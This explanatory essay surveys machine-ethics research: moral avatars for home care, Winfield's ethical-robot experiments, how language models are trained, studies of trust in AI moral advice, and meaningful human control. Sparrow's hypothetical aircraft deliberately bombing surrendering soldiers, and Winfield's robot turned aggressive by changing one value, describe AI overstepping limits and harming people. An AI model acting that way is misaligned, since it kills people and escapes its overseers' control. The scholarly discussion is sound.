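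The case for building moral reasoning into a machine is strongest where the machine works for long periods with no one else around. In a car emergency there is no time to consult anybody, but engineers can decide in advance what the car should do. Formosa and Ryan would count a car that swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians to maximise happiness as a simple moral agent. Their opponents could call the same car a product with a debatable safety feature, so the dispute is partly about words. When a patient refuses a tablet, the moral conflict is real, but there is usually time to fetch a nurse.

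Home care is like that, and it is the setting Misselhorn has in mind. She doubts that purely bottom-up systems would suit it, because their behaviour is hard to predict and explain, and she thinks it paternalistic to let experts alone decide how to weigh a patient's values. She proposes a hybrid "moral avatar". Designers would supply a framework of values based on the capabilities people need to flourish. The user would then respond to scenarios, such as how soon the robot should step in when someone has stopped moving, and the robot would learn how that person ranks privacy, health and independence. The user could always override it. This would remedy one shortcoming identified in the survey, that hardly any system let its users influence the output. But Misselhorn intends the avatar only for people who are frail but mentally capable, so the woman with dementia would not qualify.

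Winfield thought ethical robots were impossible until 2014, but then he built one. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield argued that the whole approach has an inherent limitation. Winfield explained his worries in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), where he wrote that his colleague Dieter Vanderelst had turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one by changing how it calculated a single value. A robot that can work out what is best for a person can also work out what is worst. Winfield feared dishonest manufacturers, badly chosen settings and, above all, hackers who might turn a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. In the title of his 2025 talk, he says that people probably shouldn't build ethical robots, and he also says that there are still none in the real world.

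Winfield admits that cars without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but he thinks that putting a machine's ethics into a few rules makes it a much easier target. The experiment supports this for robots built like his. To prevent bad settings, he would bar users from changing a robot's ethics, which would rule out Misselhorn's avatar.

The survey rejects a general ban, so in principle it is closest to Formosa and Ryan. But it prefers decision support, which in practice puts it close to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who do not object to programs like Corti.

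### How language models learn to behave

Developers of language models have largely reversed the order of work that the survey found, beginning with learning and adding principles later. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The collection contains much moral argument, advice and fiction, so the model learns how people talk about right and wrong, including views that its developers would reject. The developers then train the model on examples of good answers. People or other models also compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

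Some developers also write their principles down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new version of what it calls Claude's constitution in January 2026. It uses the document to produce training examples and rank answers. Most of the document explains the values and judgement Anthropic hopes the model will have, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. In the survey's terms, this is a hybrid approach. Its emphasis on good character also makes it closer to virtue ethics than most of the systems in the survey, and it has the old difficulty that good behaviour does not reveal the reasons behind it.

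Some of the survey's criticisms are now out of date. Anyone can describe a moral problem to a chatbot in ordinary language, and it will explain its answer, though the explanation may not match the process that produced it. There are also plenty of tests, as the review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar shows.

There is still no agreed standard. When people rate answers, someone has to choose the raters and decide what to do when they disagree, and when a company writes the principles, it chooses whose values count. A model may also learn something its trainers did not intend and fail in situations unlike those in its training, which is the risk described in the survey for bottom-up systems. Developers of general chatbots have done the opposite of the survey's advice to keep to narrow fields and ordinary cases, since the same model may be asked about a recipe and then about whether to stop a parent's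 treatment.

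## How people judge moral machines, and who stays in control

In their 2020 survey, Christen and his colleagues preferred machines that support human decisions to machines that make them. Such support is useful only if people respond to it sensibly, so the researchers began to study how people treat a machine that takes part in a moral decision, and whom they hold responsible afterwards.

### Thirty seconds to decide

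For *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues recruited 428 members of the public online to play drone operators in a simulation. In the rescue version, toxic gas is spreading from a chemical factory and the drone can take gas masks to only one place. In the defence version, a terrorist drone with a bomb is approaching a football stadium, and the player must choose where to shoot it down, knowing that this may kill people on the ground.

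One rescue problem offered an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 per cent chance of saving 87, or a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. On average, these options would save about 28, 44.4 and 44.2 people. The first suits someone who wants to be fairly sure of saving somebody, and the second suits someone who wants to save the most people on average. The researchers chose the problems that had most divided people in a pretest, so participants had no obvious right answer to check the advice against.

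Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order, and had 30 seconds for each. In one condition, the expert gave advice and the participant decided (a "human in the loop"). In the other, the expert decided and the participant could veto the decision (a "human on the loop"). The human and AI experts each recommended the more certain option twice and the one with the best average outcome twice, and neither gave clearly bad advice. The experiment therefore tested how people react to the label "AI" and did not measure how good a real system's advice would be.

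The trust questionnaire measured *capacity trust*, the belief that an expert is capable and reliable, separately from *moral trust*, the belief that the expert is sincere and ethical. The AI scored higher than the human on capacity trust (5.66 against 5.15) and lower on moral trust (4.46 against 5.00). Participants could mark an item as not fitting the expert. On average, about 121 did so for each moral item when rating the AI, and about 45 when rating the human. The AI's moral trust score therefore leaves out many people who thought the question made no sense for a machine.

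According to the paper's abstract, participants accepted the AI's choices more often than the human's, but the detailed results are weaker. The first two decisions showed no significant difference. In the third, 39 per cent of participants departed from the AI's choice and 46 per cent from the human's; in the fourth, the figures were 38 and 43 per cent. Across all four decisions, the average was 46 per cent for the AI and 47 per cent for the human. It is also puzzling that a six-point gap in the human's favour in the second decision was not significant, while a five-point gap in the AI's favour in the fourth was highly significant. It is safer to conclude that participants relied on the AI about as much as on the human, and perhaps slightly more towards the end.

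### Relying without trusting

Participants trusted the AI less morally, so even equal reliance on it needs explaining. Tolmeijer and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between reliance and trust. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will do its job, as someone relies on a sprinkler to water the lawn. Trusting a neighbour to water the hedge involves more, such as expecting the neighbour to treat that trust as a reason to do it. Economists make a similar distinction between the risk that someone will exploit you, which calls for trust, and the risk of an honest mistake, which calls only for reliance.

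If people think an AI has no interests of its own, they will mostly worry that it will make mistakes. Participants in the drone game needed help with probabilities under time pressure and made the final choice themselves, so doubts about the AI's sincerity had little bearing on whether to follow it. This explanation fits the higher scores for capacity, but the experiment did not test it.

Trust and reliance can also differ for other reasons. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered their teachers more credible than AI but relied more on AI because it was accessible, anonymous and free of the social drawbacks of asking a person. That can't explain the drone results, because both experts were equally available.

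Whether the expert advised or decided made almost no difference. Tolmeijer and colleagues infer that designers should worry less about levels of control and more about how AI can improve human decisions. This goes further than the evidence allows, because no participant dealt with a machine that acted alone. In both conditions, participants saw the expert's choice and could select another, and the researchers had made clear that participants were ultimately responsible.

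### The same game in India

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study with Christen as last author, compared 351 participants from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, with 302 from India. The researchers changed the names and faces in the simulation to suit each group. Neither group followed one kind of expert, human or AI, more than the other. The OECD participants again thought the AI more capable, whereas the Indian participants thought the human slightly more capable. Both groups placed more moral trust in the human.

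The larger difference was in responsibility. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 ("not responsible at all") to 7 ("very responsible"), calculated from the paper's statistical model before adjusting for age, education and other characteristics.

| Who was responsible | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (working with the AI) | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| The human expert | 4.30 | 5.10 |
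| The AI expert | 2.60 | 4.49 |
| The AI's programmer | 3.56 | 4.87 |
| The AI's seller | 3.62 | 4.72 |

Indian participants held the human expert more responsible than the machine by 0.61 points, not equally responsible as stated in the abstract. The gap was much smaller than the 1.70 points in the OECD group. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist culture may spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to an outcome, perhaps including the machine.

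That is possible, but the groups differed in more than country. The Indian participants were on average ten years older, 24 per cent were women compared with 58 per cent in the other group, and 81 per cent had studied mathematics compared with 36 per cent. Adjusting for these characteristics did not remove the difference. But the researchers also recruited the two groups through different websites, so no adjustment can separate the effect of the website from that of the country.

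### Why other studies disagree

Two other research groups asked specifically about moral advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. The first two, with 1,008 and 1,030 people in the United Kingdom, are the most relevant to the Zurich results. Participants read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group hiding in a cellar. They then saw a recommendation with a short justification, which was the same whether it came from a human or an AI.

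Participants trusted the AI less than a human adviser, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following it. When they agreed with a human adviser, they expected to agree again in future, but they tended to treat agreement with an AI as a fluke. They also distrusted advisers who would kill one person as a means of saving more, even after the researchers allowed for the participants' own views.

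The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trust AI advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI gives utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total good. In the second study, however, advice to harm someone for the greater good reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers, after controlling for whether people agreed with the advice. People expected machines to reason this way and seem to have held it against humans more.

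In Regensburg, Wolff (*What Should (A)I Do?*, 2026) found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advice. The four studies used dilemmas ranging from sacrificing lives to everyday choices between altruism and egoism. In one study, participants received advice from both sources at once, and when the advice conflicted, they went by its content and how helpful it seemed. In another, they made a decision, received advice and then decided again. Opposing advice from either source made many of them change their minds.

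Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Myers and Everett asked people how trustworthy an adviser was, while Wolff looked at what people chose after receiving advice. Someone can distrust an adviser and still find their argument persuasive. The Zurich experiment measured both trust and choices, and participants had more moral trust in the human but followed the two experts about equally often. Myers and Everett's question about trustworthiness in a moral dilemma probably measured something close to moral trust.

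The tasks also differed. The drone problems looked partly like calculations, which people may expect a computer to do well, whereas deciding whether to smother a baby requires a judgement about principle. Each participant in Zurich rated a human and an AI side by side, while each participant in Myers and Everett's first two studies saw only one kind of adviser. These differences could explain why overall trust was higher for the AI in Zurich and for the human in Kent, but only an experiment that varied them one at a time could show which matters.

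### The robot that bombed surrendering soldiers

In all these experiments, the machine gave advice or a person could overrule it. Responsibility is harder to settle when the machine acts alone. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

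Sparrow argued that nobody can justly be blamed. The programmer and the commander could not control what the aircraft decided, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer. This is Matthias's responsibility gap applied to war. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

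In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher added that people are retributivists, meaning that when an agent causes harm, they want somebody to suffer for it. If nobody deserves to suffer, there is a *retribution gap* between what people want and what justice allows. They may then blame an engineer who took every precaution, or they may blame the machine and excuse a careless human. A manufacturer could encourage the second mistake. If the desire for punishment often goes unsatisfied, people may also lose confidence in the law.

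In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested how people respond to Sparrow's case. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, with separate questions for causal and moral responsibility.

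Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the human pilot more morally responsible than the robot. This difference was largest in Germany. Even so, the robot's average responsibility score was above the midpoint of the scale overall and in both the United States and Germany. In Japan, it did not differ significantly from the midpoint. Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants evidently did not.

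In all three countries, the general received more blame for sending the robot than for sending Woods, though still less than Woods received as the pilot. The average blame for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions. Some of the blame that a human pilot would have received seems to have shifted to the general. Kneer and Christen later cite the general's ratings when they write that people partly clear superiors of blame for working with an autonomous system, but participants blamed the general more when the pilot was a machine.

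The score for EMEX2 is much higher than the 2.64 that participants in the first drone experiment gave their AI expert on a similar scale. This may be because the drone players made the final decision and could see themselves as responsible, whereas EMEX2 chose its target alone. The story also describes EMEX2 as a decision-maker, which may have led readers to imagine something closer to a person than any existing weapon is.

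### What blame can show

None of this makes EMEX2 a moral agent. The ratings show what 307 people thought, but whether a machine understands moral rules or can answer for its actions depends on the machine. People could be wrong about this, just as they can be wrong about whether a defendant is guilty. Kneer and Christen write that "it makes no sense to attribute moral responsibility to autonomous systems" and call the blame misplaced. Their position goes further than the survey, which took no side on moral agency.

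Kneer and Christen offer two possible explanations for the blame. People may really believe that such a system has malicious intentions, or they may treat it as if it had intentions because that is a convenient way to make sense of its behaviour, and then blame it without believing that anyone is there to blame. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the two would need different remedies. Better information about the technology might correct the first mistake, but it would do less about the second, because people who make it already know that the machine has no intentions.

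A more serious reason to consider the ratings is that some theories of responsibility give a central place to attitudes such as blame and resentment. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate about machines partly repeats an older dispute about how much weight those attitudes should carry. If being responsible is closely tied to being someone others appropriately blame, ordinary reactions are at least relevant evidence. But those reactions may not be appropriate, since resenting a machine that cannot understand the resentment may be as much a mistake as resenting the weather.

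Danaher thinks retribution is the right attitude to wrongdoing, so for him a retribution gap leaves a legitimate demand unmet. Kraaijeveld, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that retributive intuitions cannot justify punishment when a robot does harm and there is no clear culprit, and that people should take responsibility for managing those intuitions. On that view, Kneer and Christen have measured a tendency that courts and the public should resist. Their results are useful either way, because a legislator who wants to stop companies from shifting blame onto their machines needs to know how readily the public would accept it.

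### Keeping people in control

If a machine cannot answer for what it does, people can decide who will answer for it before anyone uses it. The 2017 evaluation schema that Christen wrote with Burri and four others is meant for this stage before use. According to its summary on PhilArchive, procurement agencies and others can use it to examine, in several steps, the ethics of autonomous systems for security work, including weapons.

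The schema assesses mobility and learning separately, so a buyer can see differences that asking only whether a system is "autonomous" would miss. A patrol robot that moves freely but never learns may go somewhere it should not, even though its rules stay the same. A fixed camera system that keeps learning may come to flag different people from those it flagged when the agency tested it.

An assessment before purchase also helps assign responsibility, because an agency that examined a risk and bought the system anyway can answer for that decision. Sparrow could reply that even a careful agency might not have foreseen the bombing. That is a fair objection to buying a weapon whose choice of targets nobody can predict, but a much weaker one to buying a robot that searches a collapsed building.

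The other response is to keep people in control during use, a requirement usually called *meaningful human control*. As Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise it in their drone study, a system should respond to input from human experts, and every decision it makes should be traceable to a human. Having someone present to authorise the use of force is not enough, because an operator who approves hundreds of targets a day without time to examine them controls very few of the decisions they sign off.

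In the drone study, participants held themselves just as responsible when the expert decided and they could only veto as when they decided themselves, so a feeling of responsibility is a poor test of control. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a person with little real power may become a scapegoat for what the AI proposes. They also conclude that AI should take part in ethical decisions only if a human carries the moral responsibility. These points are in tension, because giving a person responsibility without the time or information to exercise it would create such a scapegoat. They recommend that, when time is short, the system make clear which value guided its choice, such as saving the largest expected number of people. An operator can assess that in a few seconds, even without time to redo the calculation.

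*Who is controlling whom?*, a 2023 paper by Christen and colleagues at the University of Zurich and elsewhere, is about meaningful human control in security. The title's question applies even when a human makes the final choice, because a system that selects the options, orders them and sets the time limit can still greatly influence the outcome. In the drone game, the operator chose among three locations that somebody else had selected, one of them already marked as the expert's preference.

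A companion experiment from the same year, *Human control redressed*, compares how predictable AI and humans are in a task that requires real effort. A concern with prediction also lay behind the 2004 display for Ada, but this experiment adds humans as a standard of comparison. The comparison matters because officers and hospital managers already supervise people whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect predictability only from machines.

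However, predictability can mean knowing how often a system will be wrong or knowing which cases it will get wrong. A supervisor who knows only that a system gets nine cases in ten right can decide whether to use it at all, but cannot tell when to step in, so a right of veto is of little use.
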